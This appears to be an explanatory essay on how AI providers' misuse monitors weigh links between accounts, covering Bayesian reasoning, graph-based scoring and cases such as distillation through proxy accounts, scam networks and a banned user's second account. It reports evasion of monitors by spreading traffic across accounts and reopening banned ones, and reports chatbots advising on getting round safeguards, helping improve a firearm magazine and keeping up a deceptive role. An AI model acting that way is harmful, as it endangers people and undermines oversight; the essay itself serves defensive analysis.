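# Judging AI requests by the requester's network: useful evidence and guilt by association

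## What an AI monitor can know about a requester's connections

Companies that sell access to AI models screen what people ask those models to do. Most of the work falls to AI monitors: automated systems, often language models or classifiers themselves, that check requests for misuse and can trigger a review or a restriction. The requester is whoever sent the request, which may be a person, an organisation or an AI agent. A monitor can judge a request by its wording alone, but the provider usually also holds information about the sender and about other accounts connected to the sender. Using those connections may help it catch people who would otherwise slip through. It also invites the charge of guilt by association, which means treating someone as a wrongdoer because of a tie that is not adequate evidence of their own conduct. (Data scientists use the same phrase, without blame, for any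 estimate about one person that draws on facts about the people around them.)

Suppose an account asks a model to write a network scanner, a program that tries the addresses on a network and lists the machines that answer and the services they run. System administrators use scanners to keep track of their own equipment, and intruders use them to look for a way in. The request looks harmless and the account has no record of trouble, but it shares something with an account that the provider banned last month for planning to break into a hospital's computer network.

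How much a connection to a banned user should matter depends on what the two accounts share, even when the request is word for word the same. If they share a payment card, the banned user may have opened a new account. If they share an employer, the two users may be strangers in different departments, or they may report to the same manager. If they share a university's network, thousands of students share it too. If the banned user is a friend whose phone holds the requester's number, the connection shows whom the requester knows and perhaps not much else.

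A provider that ignores the connection and judges only the text of a request like this one has very little to go on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes how a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow. A monitor that reads one request at a time will miss that user. The stakes have also risen, since OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

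### From flag to appeal

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes how the company detects and reviews suspicious messages before it bans an account. Automated tools first flag accounts or conversations. These tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained staff then assess what the tools flag in context, looking at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI uses people at this stage because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent.

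The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, escalate the case for closer review, or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI revokes the user's access. This may mean it disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews its decision.

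The scanner request would go through more automated checks before any person looked at it. According to OpenAI, a fast classifier on Astra first checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety, classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A simple scanner would probably set off the first check and pass the second. The user might see a delay or a message about an additional check. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, this does not by itself mean that it has found a violation.

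Besides checking single conversations, OpenAI assesses the account's risk. Accounts that reach set risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and, in certain cases, manual review. Short of a ban, OpenAI may add monitoring, tighten what it blocks, restrict the account's access to cyber capabilities or prompt the user to apply to a programme for vetted security researchers. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, it also switches the model to a more cautious setting that refuses most of the dual-use requests (those with both defensive and offensive uses) it would normally allow. A network scanner is dual-use software, so if a tie raised the account's assessed risk, the model might decline to write the scanner even without a ban.

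Connections between accounts already matter at the end of this sequence, because OpenAI cannot ban a user's other accounts, or keep a banned user from returning, without some way of telling that two accounts belong to one person. It is less clear whether connections also affect which accounts OpenAI suspects in the first place. OpenAI writes that it uses "a variety of signals" to assess an account's potential for misuse from its behaviour. It does not name them, which is understandable because attackers will read the document.

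### Four kinds of tie

A tie is any recorded connection between two requesters. It helps to sort ties by what they could be evidence of.

A *same-actor tie* suggests that one person or group runs both accounts. The best evidence comes from things people seldom share, such as the payment information and device identifiers that OpenAI's *US privacy policy* lists among the data the company collects. Identity checks provide even stronger evidence. OpenAI asks for an original government-issued document when it verifies an individual and lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, so a second attempt with the same passport ought to stand out. The way a network of accounts behaves together can also show that the same person or group runs them.

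A *shared-resource tie* connects people through something that many unrelated people may use, such as a campus network, a reseller or an internet address. The standard example is the internet address, which is a much less reliable guide to identity than it once was. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed describe the problem as seen at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites. Internet providers that run short of addresses put many households behind a single one, so one address may represent hundreds or even thousands of customers, who do not know they share it.

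Giotsas and Fayed compared these crowded addresses with others and found that the median share of automated traffic was about the same, at 4.8 per cent for crowded addresses and 4.7 per cent for the rest. Yet websites' rules restricted traffic from the crowded addresses three times more often, probably because many people's legitimate requests together exceeded limits meant for one person. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on such addresses, so these restrictions affect people there more. Cloudflare's researchers trained a classifier that distinguished carrier-shared addresses from private relay services and single-subscriber lines with 98 per cent accuracy. A provider can therefore avoid some of these restrictions by checking how crowded an address is before drawing conclusions from it.

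A *common-control tie* exists when the same employer, owner or administrator governs both accounts. The provider needs little inference to find this tie, because the accounts sit in the same business workspace. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, administrators of such a workspace may access and control members' accounts, including the content of their conversations. An email address at an employer's domain is weaker evidence of common control. The tie's value as evidence depends on who was behind the banned account's conduct. If a manager ordered the hospital break-in, the next account under that manager deserves close scrutiny, but if one employee planned it alone, the tie shows only that the requester works at the same firm.

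A *social tie* is a connection through friendship, family, contact or membership. OpenAI records "the people with whom you interact" on its services, and users may choose to upload the phone numbers in their address books. OpenAI converts these numbers into codes, stores them with the uploader's account, and keeps checking whether they match an existing account. It can store codes for people who have never used the service, in case they join later. In the scanner example, the banned friend could therefore have created the tie alone, by uploading the requester's number before the requester had an account. OpenAI says it keeps these records to help people find one another, and holding them does not show that its monitor uses them. But its privacy policy also lists preventing fraud and misuse among its general purposes for using personal data.

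The records do not identify the kind of connection. Two accounts that share a payment card may belong to one person, a married couple, or a small firm with one company card, or the card may be stolen. A monitor has to estimate which of these is the case before giving the shared card any weight, and an error in that estimate affects every later judgment.

### The requester's own record

Much of what a provider knows beyond the request itself is about the requester alone. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company considers past and repeat violations when it chooses a penalty, and its reviewers look at behaviour over time. If the scanner account had itself asked last week how to get into a hospital's network, holding that against the account would not be guilt by association.

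With a same-actor tie, the monitor can be wrong only about identity. If the card really does show that the banned user opened the scanner account, then the banned account's record is the requester's own. With a tie to an employer, a campus or a friend, the monitor could have every fact about the tie right and still be wrong about the requester, because the conduct in question is someone else's. Even an account's own history can mislead if people share a login or someone breaks in. OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account when its activity suggests that an outsider has compromised it.

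### Counting the mistakes

A few standard quantities describe how well a monitor works, whether or not it uses a requester's connections. In an invented example, 10,000 requesters ask for network scanners, and 100 of them intend to misuse the tools.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misusing the service | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not misusing it | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

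The base rate is the share of all requesters who are misusing the service, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent. Recall is the share of misusers whom the monitor flags, here 80 per cent. A false positive is an innocent requester whom the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent requesters it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged requesters who are misusing the service, here 80 of 278, or about 29 per cent. Although the monitor is right about 98 per cent of innocent requesters, roughly seven in ten of those it flags are innocent, because innocent requesters outnumber misusers 99 to 1.

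Providers can choose to block more benign prompts so they can be more confident of catching harmful ones. Anthropic did this with its Claude Fable 5 model by setting its classifiers with a larger "safety margin" than for earlier models. This choice especially affects requests for security tools, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things.

Nobody outside the companies can fill in a table like this one for a real service. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives the nearest public figures. Between January and June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but we can't calculate an error rate from these figures. Some people whom Anthropic banned wrongly will not have appealed, and some who appealed and lost may have been innocent. A false positive rate would also require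 a count of all innocent users, including the great majority whom Anthropic never banned. Successful appeals don't measure recall either, because misusers who escaped notice had no ban to appeal.

### Suspecting someone and penalising them

A tie can affect a provider's decisions in two ways, which are easy to confuse but can occur separately. In *association inference*, the provider raises or lowers its estimate of one requester's risk because of what it knows about those connected to them. In a *collective sanction*, it penalizes members of a group for what one or some of them did.

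OpenAI's rules for businesses that build products on its models allow it to cut off a group of users without judging each one. A business can attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to each request. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold and the business has not supplied identifiers, the company may temporarily revoke access for the entire organisation. The other users lose access because OpenAI cannot tell them apart from the one it suspects. If the business has supplied identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, but it warns that repeated violations can still lead to the whole organisation losing access.

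A company's accounts can be suspended together even when nobody has done anything wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to a company called Belo, whose staff relied on Claude for their daily work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that access was restored after 15 hours and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive.

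Association inference can also happen without anyone losing access. In the scanner example, suppose the monitor raises the requester's estimated risk slightly because of the friendship and sends the request to a human reviewer, who sees an ordinary scanner and dismisses the flag. The requester has still lost some privacy, since a stranger read their conversation because of something a friend did.

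The question is when using a requester's ties helps a monitor find misuse, and when it holds people responsible for what others did. Numbers like those in the table can settle the empirical part, which is whether a tie improves the monitor's estimates. But even if it does, the provider might have no right to act on the tie, or might be entitled to take a second look but not to ban the requester.

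## Links that show several accounts belong to one actor or scheme

Some misuse exists only as a pattern across accounts, so a monitor can miss it even if it assesses each request correctly on its own. This is the strongest case for using links between accounts, and the one where guilt by association is the least concern. The link is either part of the wrongdoing or identifies the wrongdoer, so nobody is blamed for a stranger's actions. This all assumes that the provider has correctly understood what the link is.

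### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic, they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell the access.

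The individual prompts could look ordinary. One kind, which Anthropic paraphrases, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to back its insights with real data and complete reasoning, as many honest customers might. It looked suspicious once variations of it had arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together and who ran them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which an operator spreads work over many accounts to get more done and attract less attention. It used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request, to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as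 a single operation because it used several types of account, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

Most of these signals prove little alone. Suppose thirty students do the same exercise at ten in the morning, on a campus network, with accounts that their department pays for. Their prompts are nearly identical, their timing is coordinated, and they share a payer and an internet address. Linking their accounts would be correct, but only because the students are in the same class. Nothing in their metadata leads to a rival laboratory, and nobody opened the accounts under a false name. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic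 is the injured party, and in February it gave no figure for accounts it had linked to a campaign by mistake.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out in September, describes larger campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
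| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign was about nine times the size of the three February campaigns combined. The smallest campaign, Xiaomi's, best shows why a monitor needs to look across accounts. Xiaomi spread its requests over more than 1,500 accounts, or about 13 requests a day from each, so anyone watching just one account would have seen a fairly light user.

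Banning such accounts one at a time achieves little, because the proxy services replace them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic's policy is therefore to attribute proxy accounts to a specific organisation where it can, and then act against everything it connects to that organisation. A replacement account has no history, so a monitor that judged it alone would have to start gathering evidence again.

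The policy depends on accurate attribution, though, and several organisations can share an account. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February Anthropic described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Evidence that one operator runs a group of accounts therefore does not show that one organisation wrote all the requests.

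Distillation is not the only misuse that hides in this way. Anthropic's September report also covers a studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, while Claude played most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 users talked to more than 4,700 of these invented characters. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play product. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the way the studio made money from it was visible from inside any exchange. (In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning did pick up the harm, but it stayed in character anyway.)

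### A scam network and the people who work in it

A scheme can also involve many people with separate jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The network was probably operating in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Users in the network ran fake dating profiles, posed as investment experts, and impersonated police forces to demand payment of invented fines. They also used ChatGPT for ordinary office tasks like translating messages and drafting staff announcements.

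OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how another Cambodian operation, which targeted men in Indonesia, divided its work. A "receptionist" started the romantic conversation and then passed the target to a "mentor", who pressed him for larger and larger payments. Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to talk to Indonesian-speaking workers. Someone who saw only the account used for translation might have thought it belonged to a normal workplace, but users in the same network were generating daily reports that listed each victim with an estimate of how much money the scammers could still extract.

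If a firm's business is fraud and several accounts help run it, those accounts belong to one group even though no one person runs them all. Their users share more than an employer, because each is taking part in the fraud, and the provider can say so based on that user's own conduct.

However, people who take part in a scheme may not have chosen to. Some users in the Poipet network kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts, and whether people forced into scamming by traffickers could face prosecution. OpenAI warns that people who carry out scams can themselves be exploited, and that it cannot determine any particular person's circumstances from the conversations.

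The network is good evidence of what an account was doing, but not of how much its user deserves blame. I don't think this undermines the bans.

A message does the same damage to its recipient whether the writer is willing or a captive working under threat, and closing the account stops the message in both cases. But OpenAI also passed indicators from the network to other companies and the authorities, and a person those indicators identify could be a suspect or someone who needs rescue.

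### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that appeared to break its rules on violence. OpenAI banned the account after human reviewers examined it, but decided that the conversations did not show credible and imminent planning and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a village in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school.

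A mass shooter in Canada used a second ChatGPT account to evade a ban. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this in a letter to the Canadian government two weeks after the attack. In the letter, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote that the company already had a system for spotting people who open new accounts after a ban, including bans for violence. The system did not detect her second account, and OpenAI found it only after her name became public.

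How she used the second account is less certain. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which did not disclose its sources. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI closed the first account after she asked about mass-killing scenarios at a real shopping mall, and that ChatGPT, through the second account, gave her advice on avoiding its safeguards and information about using a shotgun in a classroom. According to a later Mother Jones article, described in Owen's *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), ChatGPT praised a 3D-printed ammunition magazine in September 2025 and helped her improve it. That was three months after the ban, so presumably she was using the second account.

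If OpenAI had linked the accounts, it could have closed the second one under its existing policy, which extends a ban to a user's other accounts. It could also have read the new conversations alongside the old ones. A question about a 3D-printed magazine might come from a hobbyist, but it would have been much more alarming from someone OpenAI had banned that summer over mass-killing scenarios, and it might have led the company to reconsider calling the police. None of this would have required judging her by anyone else's conduct.

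Linking the accounts could not have corrected OpenAI's decision in June, because that decision was about the first account, and OpenAI already had that account's conversations. O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria the company would now refer that account to the police, which requires no link to another account. Much of the litigation is also about the June decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the police and that its global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. Closing a second account also would not have kept the user from using another company's chatbot, and nobody can say what the police would have done with a referral.

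Searching for one known person is much easier than checking every new account against every banned one, so the fact that OpenAI found the link soon after learning her name doesn't show that it would have been easy to find without it. A matching system that wrongly links only one in a thousand honest newcomers to a banned user would still accuse a thousand people out of a million. A provider can reduce that number by requiring better evidence for each match, but it will then miss more banned users who return.

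The failure may have had a simpler cause. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's help pages gave people with deactivated accounts instructions for registering again. OpenAI declined to comment on the suit's specific allegations. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) If the allegation is correct, OpenAI's customer service was helping banned users return while the company ran a detection system meant to keep them out.

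### Who runs the account and who wrote the request

In the Tumbler Ridge case, one person ran both accounts and wrote what was in them. When a proxy service resells access to Claude, the service runs the accounts and its customers write the requests. Suppose one customer uses it to fix bugs in a website. A monitor would be right to link the service's thousands of accounts, since they have one operator, but that link wouldn't justify inferring that this customer is helping to distil Claude.

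Such customers may have no way to find out whom they are dealing with. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it, probably to harvest customers' exchanges for training. Some customers of proxy services know they are getting around a regional restriction. Anthropic can hold that against them, but as their own offence, which is less serious than distillation. Anthropic can also close the operator's accounts without deciding anything about the customers, since the operator obtained access by fraud and had no right to sell it.

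A monitor can also mistake many people for one. Anthropic found an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a laboratory associated with a state. The account's operator had logged in through proxies also used by a banned group of accounts. The account was a reseller's relay, though this evidence could have suggested a single alarming user. More than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through it within days, and one of them produced the grant application in about an hour. The shared proxies helped to show what kind of account this was, but not what the other customers were doing.

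Some people appear in a provider's records without having chosen to use an intermediary. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which sells access to its own Kimi models, was forwarding customers' requests to Claude without telling them and showing them Claude's answers. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One customer, an engineer working on a system for a large Chinese state-owned company, exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic while believing they were going only to Kimi. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and replayed them to Claude later, so those users were not asking Claude for anything.

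These Moonshot customers' words passed through fraudulent accounts, but the customers took no part in the fraud and were arguably among its victims. A provider may still judge what they wrote. Another Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anything wrong with that request does not depend on whether Moonshot distilled anything.

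If OpenAI bans a teenager, the parent's account may have the same payment card, home address and perhaps tablet. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts to set controls, and such a link is evidence that the accounts belong to different people. The teenager may still have started using the parent's account, which OpenAI could only tell from activity on that account after the ban.

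Theft can make an innocent customer look like part of a scheme. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. In one case that Anthropic describes, attackers stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account and its history were genuine, but its owner was not the requester during that time. The dates of a theft are therefore important evidence. OpenAI asks customers who appeal against a deactivation for the dates of any suspected compromise and details of any card charges they do not recognise.

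Stolen cards are even harder to interpret. If a thief uses a woman's card to open forty accounts, the card correctly links those accounts to one another, but it also links them to the woman's own account, which wrongly suggests that the thief controls that account too.

### What a provider has to show

A provider can treat a shared resource as linking two accounts to one actor when it has good evidence that the same person or group controlled both at the relevant time. Sharing alone is rarely enough. The provider should first check how many other accounts use the resource, as it would with an internet address used by many people.

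The provider then needs further evidence that the same innocent explanation would not produce. A shared home address adds very little to a shared card, because a family living together would produce both. Stronger evidence would be the new account continuing the banned user's unfinished work, for example by uploading a file that only the banned account had used. The more ordinary the shared thing is, the more of this evidence the provider should want. It should also check whether a reseller, an employer, a class or a thief would explain everything it has seen.

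Even good evidence of common control only shows who runs the accounts. Before adding the banned account's record to the requester's, the provider must also show that whoever controls the accounts wrote the request or had someone write it. The provider can presume this for most personal accounts unless there are signs of sharing or theft, but not for an account that behaves like a relay.

Stopping a scheme and deciding who is to blame for it require different evidence. A provider can close accounts once it has proof that their operator opened them by fraud. It needs to know who wrote the requests only when it wants to hold them against a particular person, for example by banning that person's other accounts or giving a name to the police. If it waited for proof of authorship before closing any accounts, it might act only after the damage was done, because people who run large schemes work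 hard to remove the evidence that would connect their accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's February campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and delay would have lost that advantage.

The account that asked for a network scanner shares a payment card with the user banned over the hospital plot. The card alone gives the provider a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that the same actor is behind both accounts. If the account also uploads the list of hospital machines that the banned user had been compiling, a shared household or office is no longer a good explanation for the links. Unless someone has broken into the account, the provider can then reasonably treat the two users as one.

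## Guilt by association as a statistical inference

Most ties do not show that two accounts belong to one actor. Suppose the user banned over the hospital plot is only a friend of the person who wants the network scanner, and nothing suggests that they share an account or a plan. If people with banned friends misuse the service more often than others, a monitor that uses the friendship will still, on average, estimate risk better than one that ignores it. What the provider may conclude about this requester depends on why the friends of misusers are riskier.

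### Why ties predict

One possible reason is homophily, the tendency of connected people to resemble one another. In *Birds of a Feather*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) reviewed research since the 1920s and found homophily in relationships ranging from marriage to appearing together in public. Only some of it comes from people's preferences. Baseline homophily is the resemblance that would arise if people picked their contacts at random from those available, so a student at an engineering college will mostly know engineers. Inbreeding homophily is any resemblance beyond that, and it can also arise without preference, because families, workplaces and clubs bring similar people together.

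Another possible reason is that the banned friend influenced the requester, by teaching them how to break into networks or persuading them that doing so does no harm.

The friends may also behave alike because of a shared cause, since people with ties to one another are often exposed to the same things. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. For example, the same malware might have infected both friends' laptops and be sending requests from both accounts.

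In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate the different reasons friends act alike with the old question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, or because they became friends through a shared love of thrills. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

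A provider should draw different conclusions in each case. If the friend influences the requester, the friendship is a warning about what the requester may do later, and stopping the friend may protect the requester too. If the cause is homophily, the friendship is evidence of a trait the requester already had, and stopping the friend does not change that trait. The trait may just be an interest in computer security, which most people who have it never misuse. The monitor may also have direct evidence of the trait, such as a record that the requester works in security. The friendship then adds nothing if it was evidence only of an interest in security. If malware is sending the requests, the resemblance between the two accounts is not evidence against either friend.

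A provider usually can't tell from its records which explanation is right. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave, observational data cannot separate influence from homophily without strong assumptions. More data help only if they capture the trait. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger. The researchers matched people on 46 recorded characteristics, but could still have mistaken the effect of an unrecorded one for influence.

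A correlation predicts equally well whatever produces it, at least until circumstances change, so a monitor used only for prediction can work without identifying the cause. But a provider that says the requester is dangerous, or has fallen under a bad influence, is making a claim about causes, which the correlation alone doesn't support.

### How much a tie is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a tie should move the monitor's estimate. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 1 requester in 1,000 misuses the service, and that 40 per cent of misusers and 1 per cent of everyone else have a tie to a banned account. The probability that a requester with such a tie is a misuser is then

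(0.001 × 0.4) ÷ (0.001 × 0.4 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 per cent.

Among 100,000 requesters, 40 of the 100 misusers have the tie, as do 999 of the 99,900 others.

| Group of requesters | Misusers | Others | Share who are misusers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Tie that 1% of others have | 40 | 999 | 3.8% |
| Tie that 0.1% of others have | 40 | about 100 | 29% |
| The 1% tie plus an independent content flag | 20 | about 10 | 67% |
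| The 1% tie plus an overlapping content flag | 20 | about 100 | 17% |

The tie makes misuse nearly forty times as likely, but about 96 in 100 people with the tie are innocent. If a provider banned everyone with the tie, nearly all of the bans would be mistaken.

If only 0.1 per cent of innocent requesters have the tie, the probability rises to 29 per cent. If 1 per cent of them have it, the probability reaches only about 9 per cent, even if every misuser has it too. The rarity of a tie among innocent people therefore matters a great deal, often more than how common it is among misusers. This is why a shared device is usually much better evidence than a shared campus network.

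The rate among ordinary accounts is easier to measure than the rate among misusers. Nearly all accounts are innocent, so a provider can estimate how common a tie is among ordinary accounts by counting it across all accounts. To estimate how common it is among misusers, the provider needs a fair sample of them, including those it has not caught. If it caught most of the known misusers by following ties, the 40 per cent figure will be too high.

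### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose a classifier that looks only at the text of requests flags half of all misusers and 1 per cent of everyone else, so a misuser is 50 times as likely to be flagged. Suppose also that the flag is independent of the tie within each group, so that misusers are equally likely to be flagged with or without the tie, and so are innocent people. Among the requesters with the tie, the classifier then flags 20 misusers and about 10 others. A flagged requester with the tie therefore has a 67 per cent probability of being a misuser, far higher than the tie or the flag would give alone.

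The monitor starts with odds of 1 to 999, multiplies them by 40 for the tie and by 50 for the flag, and gets about 2 to 1. This multiplication is correct only because the tie and the flag are independent.

Suppose instead that many of the innocent people with the tie are on a security course from which the provider has banned one student. They ask for scanners and attack code for homework, so the classifier flags 10 per cent of them and the other innocent people with the tie, though it still flags only 1 per cent of innocent people overall. Among people with the tie, a misuser is now only 5 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person. The classifier flags 20 misusers and about 100 others, so the probability that a flagged person with the tie is a misuser is 17 per cent. A monitor that still multiplied the odds by 50, the ratio for people overall, would report 67 per cent because it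 would count the course twice, once as a tie and once as suspicious text.

The error grows with the number of ties. Suppose a requester has three banned contacts, all from one chat group. If the monitor treats these as three independent ties, it multiplies the odds by 40 three times and calculates a probability of 98 per cent. But if everyone who knows one member of the group knows all three, the second and third contacts add no evidence, and the probability is still 3.8 per cent.

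A provider's own precautions can cause the same mistake. Suppose a provider rates an account as higher risk because of a tie, and its model therefore refuses more of that account's requests. If the monitor later treated the extra refusals as a sign of misuse, it would count the tie twice. The remedy is to measure how much more common each signal is among misusers than among other users when the other signals are present. This takes much more data than measuring each signal separately, and there may be few known cases with any particular combination.

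### Passing suspicion along a chain

Few accounts have a direct tie to a banned one, so data scientists often let scores spread further through the network. In a simple example, the provider has banned account A, whose score stays at 1. Account B has ties to A and C, and C's only tie is to B. Neither B nor C has done anything suspicious, so the scores for their own conduct are 0. In each round, the monitor gives B and C a new score equal to half the score for their own conduct plus half the average of their neighbours' current scores.

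| Round | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.281 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| Eventually | 2/7 (0.286) | 1/7 (0.143) |

The final scores are those that another round would leave unchanged. B's score must equal (1 + C) ÷ 4 and C's score must equal B ÷ 2, and the only values that satisfy both are 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. These scores are not probabilities, because the rule never uses the base rate. The score of 2/7 is close to the 29 per cent in the earlier example only by coincidence.

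The monitor counts A's ban twice in B's score. In the first round B gets 1/4, all of it from A. C then gets a score entirely from B, and part of that comes back to B and raises B's score from 1/4 to 2/7, even though C had no information of its own to add.

Suppose the provider bans every account that scores above 0.25. B exceeds that threshold, but only because of the echo. Once B is banned, the monitor sets B's score to 1, which raises C's from 1/7 to 1/2. C now exceeds the threshold too, although it has done nothing new and has no new ties. In a longer chain the bans would continue, because the next account always gets at least 1/4 from its banned neighbour and a little more from any accounts beyond it. The provider would eventually ban the whole chain because of what A did.

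The provider banned B because B's estimated score of 2/7 met the threshold, and from then on the monitor treated B as certainly guilty.

### From averaging to graph neural networks

Real systems use more refined versions of this step. Koutra's thesis, *Exploring and Making Sense of Large Graphs*, compares three, which it calls "guilt-by-association" methods: random walks with restarts, semi-supervised learning and belief propagation. It proves that they lead to very similar equations, though belief propagation must first be approximated. In each case, a matrix built from the ties, multiplied by the unknown final scores, equals the known starting labels.

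In a random walk with restarts, an imaginary walker starts at a banned account and follows ties at random, occasionally jumping back to a banned account. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there. This method treats accounts with many ties more sensibly than the averaging rule does. A banned account with a thousand ties passes at most a thousandth of its score along each one, whereas the averaging rule gives 1/2 to any account whose only tie is to that banned account.

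Semi-supervised learning uses labelled and unlabelled accounts together. It assigns scores so that, as far as possible, connected accounts have similar scores and labelled accounts have scores close to their labels.

Both methods assume that ties join similar accounts, which is not always true of fraud. *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation* (Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues, 2014) describes an online auction site where fraudsters work with accomplices. The accomplices trade with honest people to build a good reputation and with fraudsters to lend them that reputation, but never with one another. Belief propagation can handle this because it uses a table of how strongly each kind of account attracts each other kind. A tie to an accomplice can then count as evidence that someone is a fraudster, while a tie between two accomplices counts as very unlikely.

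Belief propagation also deals with the echo. The algorithm sends a message along each tie about what the account at the other end is likely to be, and its message from B to C leaves out whatever came from C. Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, explain that this makes the results exact in a network without loops, such as the chain from A to C. It is not enough in a network with loops, which are common in groups of friends. If B, C and D all know one another, a suspicion about B can travel to C, then to D and back to B, where the algorithm counts it as new evidence.

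The harm this does varies. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, tested the algorithm on four kinds of network with loops. Its answers often settled, and when they did, they were good approximations. But on a real network for medical diagnosis, the answers swung back and forth and had no obvious relation to the correct ones. Bouttier and colleagues reduce the problem by learning how much to weaken the returning messages.

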